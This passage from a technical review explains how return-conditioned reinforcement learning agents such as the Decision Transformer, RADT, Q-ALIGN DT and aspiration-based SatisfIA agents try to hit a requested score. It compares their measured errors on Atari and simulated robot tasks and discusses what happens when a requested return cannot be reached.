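They then trained it on the Atari game Pong, where the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. To reach −2, the agent has to let the opponent score. For targets from −4 to 2, the average error was between 0.14 and 0.29. A target of 4 produced an average of only 2.26, which the authors suspect was due to too few useful examples of high returns. The agent discounted later rewards, so a point after 25 seconds counted for only about a third of a point. The authors cut the games to 25 seconds because later points would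 have had little effect on the total.

One step of their training resembles hindsight labelling. The ball in Pong moves the same way whatever target the user sets, so a recorded stretch of play can serve as an example for any target. They replaced the stocks in the recorded stretches with new ones, starting from random values between −9 and 9, and couldn't reproduce their Pong results without this step. Hindsight labelling labels each run only with the return it obtained. DηN can use the same run for every target because it learns where each action leads and separately computes how well that outcome suits the request.

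### Meeting an aspiration on average

The third goal has its own line of research. Heitzig's series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024), presents the work of the SatisfIA project, which Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver later developed into a paper. They call the requested value an *aspiration*. The agent must make its expected total equal to this value and has no preference for more. The researchers hope such agents will be safer than maximisers, but the algorithm can be understood without that claim.

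The algorithm needs a world model. It also needs a game with finitely many states that never returns to a state it has left, which a move counter in the state can ensure. Before the first move, the agent works backwards from the end and computes the highest expected total that it can still get from each state and after each action:

$$Q_{\max}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + V_{\max}(s')\big], \qquad V_{\max}(s) = \max_a Q_{\max}(s,a)$$

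where $s'$ runs over the possible next states, $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward on the way there, and $V_{\max}$ is 0 when the game is over. Replacing every maximum with a minimum gives the lowest expected totals, $Q_{\min}$ and $V_{\min}$. Each state now has an interval $[V_{\min}(s), V_{\max}(s)]$, and each action has an interval $[Q_{\min}(s,a), Q_{\max}(s,a)]$.

At each move, the agent has a current aspiration $e$ inside the interval of its state, and it does the following:

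1. Give every action its own aspiration. This is $e$ if $e$ lies in the action's interval, and otherwise the end of the interval that is closest to $e$.
2. Pick one action whose aspiration $e_-$ is at or below $e$, and one whose aspiration $e_+$ is at or above $e$.
3. Play the higher action with probability $p = (e - e_-)/(e_+ - e_-)$ and the lower one otherwise. If both aspirations equal $e$, any probability will do.
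4. When the next state is known, set its aspiration at the same relative position in the state's interval as the action's aspiration had in the action's interval.

Suppose that one action is worth exactly 2 points, another is worth exactly 10, and the aspiration is 5. The probability of the higher action is

$$p = \frac{5-2}{10-2} = 0.375$$

and the expected total is 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 2 = 5.

Step 4 matters when an action can lead to different states. For example, an action might give no immediate reward and lead with equal probability to a poor state with the interval [0, 4] or a rich state with the interval [4, 16]. The action's interval is the average of these, [2, 10], and an aspiration of 5 lies 3/8 of the way along it. The new aspiration lies 3/8 of the way along the interval of whichever state the agent reaches, which is 1.5 in the poor state and 8.5 in the rich one. These average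 to 5, so the agent still meets its aspiration overall, and neither new aspiration exceeds what its state can provide.

The agent never subtracts the reward it has just received. If an action can have only one outcome, rescaling gives the same result as subtraction, because the action's interval is the next state's interval shifted up by the reward. The results differ when the reward depends on chance. Suppose an action pays 0 or 10 points with equal chance, and the agent can then collect up to 4 more, so the action's interval is [5, 9]. An aspiration of 7 is in the middle of that interval, so the agent aims for 2 more points whether it was lucky or not. If it gets exactly 2, its games end with 2 or 12 points. A per-episode matcher with a target of 7 would collect all 4 points after bad luck and none after good luck, so its games would end with 4 or 10. Both agents average 7 points, but the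 average error is 5 for the first and 3 for the second.

### Which aspirations an agent can meet

If the world model is correct, an agent can meet any aspiration in the starting state's interval, $[V_{\min}(s_0), V_{\max}(s_0)]$, and none outside it.

One half of this lemma follows from the definitions. The ends of the interval are the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy can have, so no policy can average less than the one or more than the other. For the other half, it is enough to describe a single policy that works. Before the game starts, the agent tosses a biased coin. With probability

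$$p = \frac{e - V_{\min}(s_0)}{V_{\max}(s_0) - V_{\min}(s_0)}$$

it plays the whole game to maximise the total, and otherwise it plays the whole game to minimise it. The average is $e$.

This proof also shows that an agent can match an expected total even if its scores in single games are far from it. If the interval in Breakout were [0, 200], an agent with an aspiration of 100 could meet it by playing half of its games flawlessly and losing the other half without scoring a point.

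The step-by-step algorithm has the same guarantee without committing itself to one extreme at the start. Its proof runs backwards from the end of the game, where the only possible aspiration is 0 and the agent trivially meets it. Now suppose that the agent meets its aspirations from every state that can follow the present one. After an action with aspiration $e_a$ at relative position $\lambda$ in its interval, the expected total is

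$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + (1-\lambda)V_{\min}(s') + \lambda V_{\max}(s')\big] = (1-\lambda)\,Q_{\min}(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_{\max}(s,a) = e_a$$

The agent therefore meets each action's aspiration, and the probability in step 3 mixes the two actions so that their aspirations average to the state's aspiration.

The algorithm's details affect how widely the scores spread around that average. Suppose an agent can score one point or none on each of two turns and has an aspiration of 1. On the first turn, scoring has the interval [1, 2] and waiting has the interval [0, 1]. Both contain 1, so step 1 leaves the aspiration unchanged. The agent's aspiration for the second turn is then 0 if it scored and 1 if it waited, so every game ends with exactly 1 point. If step 1 instead rescaled the aspiration to the middle of each action's interval, the agent would choose between scoring and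 waiting with equal probability on each turn. It would still average 1 point, but would end with 0, 1 or 2 points with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

Keeping the aspiration unchanged has a drawback when the aspiration lies outside an action's interval. The action's aspiration is then set to one end of the interval. An agent that plays the action must maximise or minimise the score for the rest of the game, because no other policy reaches that end.

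### Ranges and several criteria

An aspiration can also be a range, such as an expected score between 80 and 120. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues moves the range into the interval of a chosen action and shrinks the range if it doesn't fit. If the upper end of the range is the highest possible expected total, the agent has the goal of a *satisficer*, which accepts anything above a threshold. A satisficer may maximise, since the maximum is also above the threshold. But in this algorithm the range can shrink during the game until it no longer includes the maximum, so an agent that starts as a satisficer may later have to avoid maximising.

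The paper's main addition is that the agent can track several totals at once, such as points and lives lost in Breakout. A user might then ask for an expected score between 80 and 120 with at most three lives lost on average. The paper's example is a shopping trip for ten apples or oranges in any combination, at no more than one euro per item. The aspiration is now a region in a space with one dimension for each criterion. This region must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

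The expected totals that the agent can obtain from a state also form a convex region, since an agent that chooses at random between two policies can reach any point on the line between their totals. Dima and colleagues prove that deterministic policies that depend only on the current state can reach the corners of this region. Each corner is the furthest point in some direction, so reaching it means maximising a weighted sum of the criteria, which a policy of this kind can always do. With one criterion, the region is an interval with corners $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$.

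With more criteria, the region can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm works with a simpler shape inside it. For two criteria, this is a triangle whose corners are the expected totals of three reference policies, and for $d$ criteria, it takes $d+1$ policies. The triangle leaves out part of the region, but if an aspiration is feasible, some choice of deterministic reference policies gives a triangle that overlaps the aspiration. At each move, the agent picks one action freely, then one action for each corner of the triangle to offset it. It shifts and shrinks the aspiration to fit each of these actions, then calculates probabilities that bring the mixture back inside the original aspiration while making the free choice as likely as possible.

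Once the agent has its reference policies, the computation per move grows in proportion to the number of actions and polynomially with the number of criteria. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long the search for these policies takes, but in their numerical tests on random tree-shaped environments, the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of criteria.

A criterion can also record whether something happened. If it is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, its expected total is the probability of winning, so an aspiration between 0.45 and 0.55 describes an opponent that wins about half its games. Against a human learner, this would require the world model to predict the learner's moves. Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the necessary values by reinforcement learning where no world model exists, and report that preliminary experiments with one criterion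 look promising. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate the learned values are.

### Imitating recorded runs

The imitator needs only recordings, not a world model or trial games. It also doesn't plan or, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasise, search for an optimal policy. Its formula contains the probability that a return follows an action, given how the recorded players went on to play. An action may have led to 40 points because those players were careless afterwards. The imitator still gets 40 points if it is careless in the same way, so it must keep conditioning on the remaining return at every step.

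In a game without chance, and with enough recordings to know the probabilities exactly, the imitator matches the target return in every episode, although its training objective did not include the return error. At each step, it takes only actions after which some recorded player obtained exactly the return still needed. Because an action in a given state always has the same result, the next state again offers at least one such action, and the return still needed is zero when the game ends.

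Brandfonbrener and colleagues work out what remains of this when the game involves some chance. They make three assumptions:

- *Coverage*: from every starting state, a share of at least $\alpha$ of the recorded runs had the requested return.
- *Near-determinism*: after any action, the probability of anything but the usual reward and next state is at most $\varepsilon$.
- *Consistency*: the agent lowers the request by each reward it receives, as the Decision Transformer does.

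For rewards between 0 and 1 and games of $H$ steps, the imitator's average return then falls short of the target by no more than

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

If the game has no randomness after the starting state, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and there is no shortfall. Otherwise, the bound weakens quickly as the game gets longer. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $H = 10$ steps, it allows a shortfall of 1.2 points out of a possible 10. Raising $H$ to 100 makes the allowed shortfall 120 points out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Real agents may do much better than the bound, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples where the shortfall is about as large as $\varepsilon/\alpha$ suggests.

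Their theorem limits only how far the agent falls short, which suits their aim of finding high-scoring policies, but a user who wants a set level also needs a limit on how far it overshoots. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) bound the error in both directions for agents that receive one target for reward and another for safety costs. They assume near-deterministic games, recordings that cover the target, and a network able to represent the imitator's policy closely. The gap between the target and the average return then consists mainly of a small systematic error and a random error proportional to $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs. Four times as many recordings would halve the random error. This error also tends to change smoothly with the target, so nearby targets miss by similar amounts. Wachi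 and colleagues therefore play a limited number of trial games and adjust the targets according to the results.

Because the imitator learns from the totals of whole runs, it can need far more recordings than a planner. A planner can work out the value of a sequence of moves that nobody has played in full, as long as each move appears somewhere in the data, whereas the imitator needs complete runs with the requested return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic game with four states in which the returns that would point to the better opening move are extremely rare. An imitator would need on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recorded runs to learn that move in a game of $H$ steps, or about ten billion for 20 steps.

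## Whether the return obtained follows the return requested

In theory, an imitator with enough recordings hits every target in a game with no randomness. A trained network only approximates that imitator's policy and learns from a limited number of recorded games, so researchers have to let it play and compare its scores with the requested ones. The fairest test uses targets within the range of the recorded returns, because targets beyond that range raise separate problems.

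Chen and colleagues plotted the average return their Decision Transformer obtained against the target return on four Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. The two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly in Pong and on two of the robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker.

An agent's scores can correlate highly with the requested scores and still be far from them. An agent that scores 10, 20 and 30 when asked for 40, 80 and 120 has a perfect correlation and misses every target. The average score can also match the target when individual scores do not. In the one-move game with a target of 5, action B averages 5 but always scores either 0 or 10.

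### Errors in four Atari games

Tanaka and colleagues measured the return error directly. For each game, they took the range from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of the recorded returns and spread seven targets evenly across it. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100, which put neighbouring targets 16.7 points apart. They trained each network three times, and each trained network played ten games per target.

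They compared the Decision Transformer with their own version, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT), and with two other variants, StARformer and Decision ConvFormer. The table gives the average error over the seven targets, with the standard error across the three training runs:

| Game | Decision Transformer | StARformer | Decision ConvFormer | RADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 21.8 ± 5.2 | 28.8 ± 8.9 | 20.1 ± 3.2 | 11.9 ± 3.3 |
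| Pong | 20.4 ± 0.4 | 10.9 ± 3.8 | 16.6 ± 3.9 | 10.4 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 184.1 ± 137.0 | 176.5 ± 103.6 | 192.7 ± 37.2 | 40.7 ± 6.3 |
| Seaquest | 42.5 ± 18.6 | 71.0 ± 4.4 | 49.6 ± 22.1 | 21.0 ± 4.6 |

For comparison, consider an agent that ignores the request and always scores 50. Its average error over the seven targets is

$$\frac{50 + 33.3 + 16.7 + 0 + 16.7 + 33.3 + 50}{7} \approx 28.6$$

The Decision Transformer does only somewhat better than this in Breakout and worse in Seaquest. RADT's error of 11.9 in Breakout is smaller than the gap between neighbouring targets, so a user could expect to notice a change of one or two steps in the target.

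On Qbert, the Decision Transformer's average error was 184.1. An agent whose scores stay between 0 and 100 can't have an average error above 78.6, even if it misses every target by as much as possible, so the Decision Transformer must often have scored far outside the range of the targets, presumably above it. RADT reduced the error to 40.7, but always scoring 50 would still be better. The Decision Transformer's error also varied so much between training runs that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

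Averaged over the four games, RADT's error was 65.5% lower than the Decision Transformer's. Qbert contributes heavily to that figure, and the reductions in the other three games were between 45% and 51%. On twelve sets of robot recordings, the average reduction was 44.6%. The paper's introduction gives 34.4% for Atari and 54.9% for the robots, but these figures don't match its tables. In Pong, StARformer came close to RADT overall and did better at the three highest targets. Tanaka and colleagues think StARformer's stronger image-processing network may be the reason.

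### How the request gets lost

To find out what goes wrong, Tanaka and colleagues tracked the return-to-go of the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, over 100 episodes per target. With the Decision Transformer, the return-to-go fell in nearly a straight line for every target and ended far below zero, because the robot kept collecting reward at the same pace after reaching the requested total. With RADT, the decline slowed and the return-to-go levelled off near zero.

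Tanaka and colleagues blame *self-attention*, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each token $i$ receives a weighted average of vectors from itself and earlier tokens:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are the *attention scores*. They add up to 1, so more weight on the states and actions leaves less for the returns. The researchers examined the first layer of the ant's network at the state token used to predict the next action. Most of the attention went to state tokens and very little to return tokens.

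The ant may be an extreme case. The Decision Transformer's error was 23.2 on these recordings, but between 7.2 and 12.2 on the same kind of recordings from three other robots. Low attention also doesn't prove that the request has no effect on the network. Better evidence comes from changing the network so that it has to use the return.

RADT takes the return tokens out of the main sequence and brings them back in two ways. The first, the *Sequence Return Aligner*, gives each state or action token a separate attention step that covers only the returns-to-go up to that moment. The scores still add up to 1, but now all of the weight goes to returns. The network then adds the result $z_i$ to the token $x_i$, with a learned scale $\lambda_i$:

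$$x_i' = (1 + \lambda_i) \otimes z_i + x_i$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second, the *Stepwise Return Aligner*, uses only the return-to-go from the same step. Two small networks turn it into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ and apply them to the normalised token:

$$x_i' = (1 + \gamma) \otimes \mathrm{norm}(x_i) + \beta$$

The requested return changes how the network processes the state, much like the fast weights that Srivastava and colleagues had used to make a network's output depend on its commands.

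Tanaka and colleagues also tested each part alone. On the ant, the stepwise part cut the error to 19% of the Decision Transformer's, the sequence part to 42%, and both together to 15%. In Seaquest, the stepwise part cut the error only to 95% and the sequence part to 81%, but together they halved it. The sequence part did at least as well as the stepwise part in all four Atari games, perhaps because points in those games often arrive long after the actions that earned them.

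RADT took about 28% longer to train than the Decision Transformer. It scored higher on all nine robot datasets where the researchers compared the two models' best returns.

### Whether earlier returns-to-go matter

The sequence part of RADT reads earlier returns-to-go as well as the current one. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier ones are redundant. Each return-to-go is the previous one minus the reward just collected, so the whole sequence gives the same information as the latest return-to-go and the past rewards. Under the standard assumptions, past rewards add nothing to what past observations and actions already reveal about the state of the game. Similarly, the per-episode matcher of Ávila Pires and colleagues needs only one number, the stock, to describe what remains to be collected.

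In the *Decoupled Decision Transformer*, the transformer processes only observations and actions. The latest return-to-go then scales and shifts the transformer's output vector, from which the network predicts the action. RADT's stepwise part uses much the same operation, but this network applies it only once. Each step takes two tokens instead of three, which reduces the transformer's computation.

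On nine sets of robot recordings, with 100 as the score of an expert policy, the average score rose from 75.0 for the Decision Transformer to 82.6. Wang and colleagues also tested a Decision Transformer that hid all but the latest return token. It averaged 75.3, so hiding the redundant tokens made almost no difference. The gain seems to come from how the latest return enters the network, or from removing the return tokens from the sequence altogether. In the number puzzle 2048, all three versions scored about 0.93 out of 1.

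Wang and colleagues report how high the agents scored but don't measure return error, so we can't tell from their results whether the new design hits a middling target more closely. They also allow for exceptions. If two screens look nearly the same but lead to very different rewards, a record of past rewards can help the network distinguish them. This could be another reason old returns-to-go helped RADT in Atari, where the network works from images.

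### Training the actions to change with the request

Hindsight labelling never compares what the network would do in the same state under a higher and a lower request. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, add this comparison to the training. Their system, Q-ALIGN DT, has a second network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$, the return that should follow action $a$ in state $s$. At each recorded step, the training does the following:

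1. Predict an action $\hat a$ from the recorded returns-to-go.
2. Add a random amount $\delta$ to the returns-to-go and predict another action, $\hat a^{\delta}$.
3. If the request went up but the estimated value went down, or the reverse, add the difference $|Q(s,\hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s,\hat a)|$ to the training loss.

If the request rises from 40 to 50 and the estimated value falls from 42 to 39, the penalty is 3. There is no penalty if the value rises, whether to 44 or to 90, or if the network chooses the same action for both requests. The network still has to learn which level of play goes with each request by imitating the recordings, which remains part of the training loss.

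Yang and Zhang give a theoretical reason why the order should help. The bound on how far an agent falls short of its target tightens when training has fewer possible policies to choose from. With one state, two levels of request and three actions of different value, there are nine possible policies, but only six never respond to a higher request with a worse action. However, the bound describes the worst case, and the penalty encourages the right order without guaranteeing it.

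The value network learns alongside the policy, using the actions the policy would choose if its target were a fixed amount above the recorded return. When Yang and Zhang reduced this amount towards zero on HalfCheetah, the return error rose, mostly at low targets. They suspect that many different kinds of bad play have similar values, so a value network trained only on the recorded play gives weak guidance at low targets.

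They measured the error as

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\text{score}_j - \text{target}_j)^2}$$

with 30 episodes for each target. They appear to use the average of those episodes as the score, so $M$ measures how well the agent matches its targets on average. Some of their results, on a scale where an expert scores about 100, were:

| Recordings | Decision Transformer | RADT | Q-ALIGN DT |
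|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium in training | 11.4 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 16.9 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 21.4 | 18.6 | 9.0 |

"Medium" recordings come from a single policy that scores about a third as much as an expert. "Medium in training" recordings come from an agent that was still learning to play at that level.

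Q-ALIGN DT has by far the lowest average error, but the measure also rewards it for playing better. The targets ran from the bottom to the top of the benchmark's scale, so many of them were beyond the medium recordings. On the medium HalfCheetah data, the Decision Transformer's highest score was 42.6. If an agent matched every target up to 42.6 and stayed at 42.6 for all higher ones, its error over evenly spread targets from 0 to 100 would be

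$$M = \sqrt{\frac{(100 - 42.6)^3}{300}} \approx 25.1$$

An agent that ignored the request and always scored 42.6 would have an error of 29.8, which is surprisingly close to the error of the agent that follows every request it can. Q-ALIGN DT could reach 65.3 on this task, and the same formula gives an error of 11.8 for an agent that follows requests perfectly up to that score. Much of Q-ALIGN DT's advantage here therefore seems to come from its higher maximum score.

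The recordings that include expert play make a better test because they contain runs near the top of the scale. On the HalfCheetah recordings of this kind, Q-ALIGN DT's error was 1.2, against 17.6 for RADT. These recordings mix medium and expert play, so they probably contain few runs in between, and the value estimates may have helped the network match targets in that range. RADT did better on two of the three Hopper datasets.

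A value estimate doesn't necessarily help an agent follow requests. Yang and Zhang tested two earlier systems, QT and QCS, which use value estimates to push the policy towards the most valuable actions. Their average errors were 34.2 and 32.8, much worse than the Decision Transformer's, because they tend to play for a high score whatever the target.

Q-ALIGN DT also has a small convolution layer, which mixes neighbouring tokens before the attention step. Without it, the average error rose from about 9 to 13, still well below the Decision Transformer's, so most of the improvement seems to come from the training method.

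Yang and Zhang then tested the HalfCheetah agents on a task the agents hadn't trained on, running at a specified speed. They converted each speed into a target return by linear interpolation and changed nothing else in the request. Q-ALIGN DT had an average return of −142, while the Decision Transformer, RADT and three other systems ranged from −755 to −1,299. A method trained on the speed task reached −122. Yang and Zhang haven't tested Q-ALIGN DT on games played from images, so its errors in Breakout or Qbert are unknown.

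### How one small network reads the number

Joseph Bloom, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, traced the requested return through a network with a single transformer layer. The game is a small grid with obstacles that move at random. An agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal square, and less the longer it takes. It loses 1 point if it hits an obstacle or a wall, which ends the game, and gets 0 if it survives without reaching the goal. The network received only the current state and return-to-go.

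The agent had learned three kinds of behaviour. With a target of −1, it walked into obstacles and stayed away from the goal. With a target of 0, it avoided both. With a target of 0.9, it avoided the obstacles and went to the goal.

The return-to-go enters this network as a vector whose length depends on the return-to-go's value. The network has two *attention heads*, each of which calculates its own attention scores. A larger return-to-go favours moving forward over turning right, but only if one of the heads copies the return information to the state token. One head mostly attended to the return-to-go when the square ahead was empty. When something was in the way, it attended to the state instead, which made moving forward less likely.

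Bloom then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. Without the head just described, an agent with a target of 0.9 walked into obstacles. Without the other head, an agent with a target of −1 entered the goal from above. It entered from the left only when he disabled the feed-forward layer that follows the heads. The network therefore used different components for different combinations of target and grid situation, rather than a single component for playing badly.

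In Bloom's network, turning attention away from the return was part of how the agent avoided obstacles, so low attention to the return can be useful. This complicates the diagnosis by Tanaka and colleagues. Their finding that the ant's return hardly depends on the target is stronger evidence that its network ignores the request. Bloom warns that his analysis wasn't very rigorous. He also simplified the network to make it easier to analyse, and he considers the result only weak evidence about larger networks.

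### Ignored requests, thin data and chance

An agent can miss a target within the recorded range because its network doesn't respond to the requested return, because the recordings contain few games at that level, or because the game is random. The simulated ant robot is the clearest example of the first cause. When Tanaka and colleagues replaced the Decision Transformer with RADT, the error fell from 23.2 to 3.5. The recordings and the robot stayed the same, so scarce data and randomness can't explain the part of the error that disappeared.

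Their results on other recordings look more like a shortage of data. These are the average errors over four robots:

| Recordings | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Medium in training | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium and expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

Recordings of an agent in training cover many levels of play, whereas a single medium policy produces similar returns most of the time. On the medium HalfCheetah dataset, RADT's error was barely lower than the Decision Transformer's (36.3 against 36.9). Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in that dataset. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because they measured each error relative to the range of returns in its own dataset, so a small miss counts as a large error if that range is narrow.

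A network can also learn to ignore the requested return if nearly every recorded run has the same return, because the return label then does little to help it predict the action. Tanaka and colleagues found that some of the networks they tested obtained about the same return whatever the target, and they think these networks had overfitted to the return levels where the data were concentrated.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent misses its target score because of scarce data or chance, as Bloom's agent shows. It was accurate when asked for −1, 0 or scores near the top of the scale, but it scored about 0.8 when asked for 0.3. To score 0.3, the agent has to reach the goal late, at roughly the right moment, while obstacles keep getting in its way. Bloom first attributed the error to the random obstacles and the small number of recorded games with low positive scores.

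A reader objected that random obstacles needn't affect the average. The agent might not be able to arrive after exactly 14 steps, but it could aim for somewhere between 10 and 18 and be right on average. Bloom agreed that this might be true with unlimited data and put more weight on the shortage of examples. He added that arriving at the wrong time probably adds little to the network's training loss compared with confusing success and failure, so the network may never learn precise timing.

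Repeated games at the same target can separate an error in the average from the scatter around it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - R^{*})^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[R] - R^{*}\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

Ignoring the request or having too little data usually increases the first term, because it makes the average wrong. Chance in the game or in the agent's choice of actions increases the second. If an agent with a target of 50 scores 30 in half of its games and 70 in the rest, the first term is 0 and the second is 400. Lucky runs in the recordings can also distort the average, so the two terms don't perfectly separate chance from other causes of error. Tanaka and colleagues report only the combined absolute error, so it is unclear how much a better network could reduce RADT's remaining error of 11.9 in Breakout.

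## Requests for returns that cannot be reached

A user can request a score that the agent can't reach. An agent with a correct world model could detect this by computing the lowest and highest expected totals available from its current state, and it could reject any target outside that range. A policy trained on hindsight labels has no such limits to check, so it picks an action whatever the target is.

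### Four kinds of unreachable request

In one example game, the player walks past four coins and can pick up each one for 1 point or leave it, but can't turn back. The player can't meet a request for 6 points because the coins are worth only 4 points in total.

A request for 4 points can be met at the start, but not once the player has left a coin behind. Low requests can also become impossible to meet, since a player who already has 2 points can't give one back to finish with 1.

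A return can also be possible but missing from the recordings. If no recorded player took more than two coins, the recordings include no 4-point game. The missing return may also fall between recorded ones, as when the user wants 2 points but every recorded player took either no coins or all four.

Two targets set together may also conflict. Suppose the last two coins lie among spikes, and the player loses a life collecting each one. The player can score 4 points or finish without losing a life, but cannot do both in the same game.

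An agent that generalises well might work out how to take four coins after seeing others take two, but it cannot score 6 points however well it generalises. Both requests are above every recorded return, so it is impossible to tell from the recordings alone which one cannot be reached.

### Why the agent plays on

With hindsight labels, the training data contains only requests that were met, so the network gets no examples of impossible ones. Its output layer assigns each action a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and has no output for refusing a request.

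How the network responds to an unfamiliar return depends on how it encodes returns. In the Decision Transformer, a linear layer turns the return into a vector, so an excessive request can produce a vector unlike any from training. The Atari version then squashes each entry of the vector to between −1 and 1, so two very large requests may produce almost the same vector. The training loss does not directly constrain the network's output for either request.

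The countdown can also turn a reasonable request into an unreasonable one. Suppose a game lasts 60 seconds and offers 1 point per second. The target is 50, but the agent misses every other point:

| Time left | Points so far | Return-to-go | Points needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0 | 50 | 0.83 |
| 40 s | 10 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 30 s | 15 | 35 | 1.17 |
| 10 s | 25 | 25 | 2.50 |
| 2 s | 29 | 21 | 10.50 |

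With 40 seconds left, the agent needs every remaining point, so the next miss puts the target out of reach. A check against the largest recorded return wouldn't catch a return-to-go of 21 with 2 seconds left, because 21 is an ordinary value early in the game. It just never occurs that late in the recorded runs. RvS uses the average reward per remaining step as its label (last column of the table). The requested label would rise to 10.5, although no recorded run could have a label above 1.

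### Prompts beyond the best recorded return

Chen and colleagues set high targets to get high scores from the Decision Transformer. In Breakout and Pong, they asked for 90 and 20 points, about the best return in the recordings, and the agents averaged 77 and 17. In Qbert and Seaquest, they asked for 2,500 and 1,450 points, about five times the best recorded return, and the agents averaged 2,216 and 1,129. They also report that requests above the recorded maximum can work in some games, such as Seaquest, which they take as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

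The Qbert and Seaquest scores are weak evidence for that. If 2,500 was five times the best recorded return in Qbert, the best was about 500. Yet plain behaviour cloning, which received no target, averaged 2,464. In Seaquest it averaged 969, although the best recorded return was supposedly about 290. A clone is unlikely to beat its best example by so much, so the targets and the final scores were probably on different scales. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) used the same archive of DQN play in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* and note that its rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1. Clipping counts any gain as 1 point, however many points the game displays.

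Chen and colleagues asked for expert-level returns on all the simulated robots except HalfCheetah, where half the expert return worked better. They attribute this to the relatively low returns in the HalfCheetah recordings.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared how the Decision Transformer and RvS controlled a two-legged walking robot as the requested return rose past the recorded maximum. When most of the recordings had low returns, RvS followed the request up to about the best recorded return and then got much worse. It stayed steady on two datasets with better performance, and the Decision Transformer stayed steady on all three.

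Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer tolerated out-of-range requests because it ignored them. Its attention layers can give an unfamiliar return token little weight, whereas RvS has to process the return together with the state. To test this, they combined the return and the state into a single token, so that attention could not weight them separately. The modified transformer responded strongly to the requested return, and its performance fell quickly when the request went out of range.

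Giving little weight to the requested return may cause the agent to make errors within the range of recorded returns, but it also keeps requests outside that range from disrupting its play. A network that has to use the return may follow ordinary requests more closely, but it needs some protection against absurd ones.

### Training for excessive requests

The remedy of Nguyen and colleagues, *ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning*, makes two changes to the training. The first is to draw high-scoring runs more often. The method sorts the runs into 20 bins by return and gives bin $b$ the weight

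$$w_b = \frac{f_b}{f_b + \lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\bar r_b - \hat r|}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $f_b$ is the bin's share of all runs, $\bar r_b$ is its average return and $\hat r$ is the best recorded return. A smaller $\kappa$ favours the best runs more strongly. Suppose $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 20$. A bin that holds 40% of the runs, with an average 60 points below the best, gets a weight of about 0.05. A bin that holds only 1% of the runs, all close to the best, gets about 0.5. Training then draws from the small bin ten times as often as from the large one.

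The second change trains the network on excessive requests. It takes runs from the top 5% and raises their returns-to-go by a random amount, enough to bring each run's total to at least the best recorded return. The network must still predict the recorded actions. If the best run scored 100, a run that scored 97 might be labeled 108, with its actions unchanged. In effect, the network learns to respond to any excessive request with the best play in its training data.

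Nguyen and colleagues tested the resulting method on nine robot datasets, always requesting the expert return. RvS's average score rose from 64.6 to 76.5, and the Decision Transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9. The largest change was on HalfCheetah recordings from an agent in training, where RvS had collapsed to −0.4 and now scored 40.4. Weighting alone didn't prevent the collapse at high requested returns, so training with raised labels was necessary.

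A method is reliable in this sense if asking for too high a score doesn't make it play worse, even when it misses the target. This is useful for someone who wants the highest score. It may be less useful for someone who wants several levels of play, because weighting the training runs means the network learns from fewer low-scoring ones.

A simpler protection is to replace every excessive request with the best recorded return. But the best setting for RvS was 80% of the recorded maximum with medium recordings of the walking robot, and the maximum itself with the other two datasets. Nguyen and colleagues also object that such a cap rules out playing better than the recordings. In the 60-second game, the cap would not correct the return-to-go of 21 with 2 seconds left.

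### A score target with a cost limit

Some agents receive one target for reward and another for cost, such as damage or lives lost. After each step, the *constrained decision transformer* subtracts the reward received from the first target and the cost incurred from the second. Wachi and colleagues tested trained policies of this kind by fixing the reward target at the return of the best recorded run and varying the cost target. One policy exceeded the cost targets, another was far too cautious, and a third exceeded some targets and was far too cautious at others.

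Conflicting targets could explain some of these failures. The recorded run with the highest reward may also have had a high cost, so a user who asks for that reward with a low cost limit may be requesting a combination that no recorded run achieved. The theory of Wachi and colleagues therefore requires recordings that cover both targets together. In the coin game, a file might contain 4-point runs with two lives lost and 2-point runs with none, but no 4-point runs without a lost life. The plotted results don't separate such conflicts from ordinary network errors.

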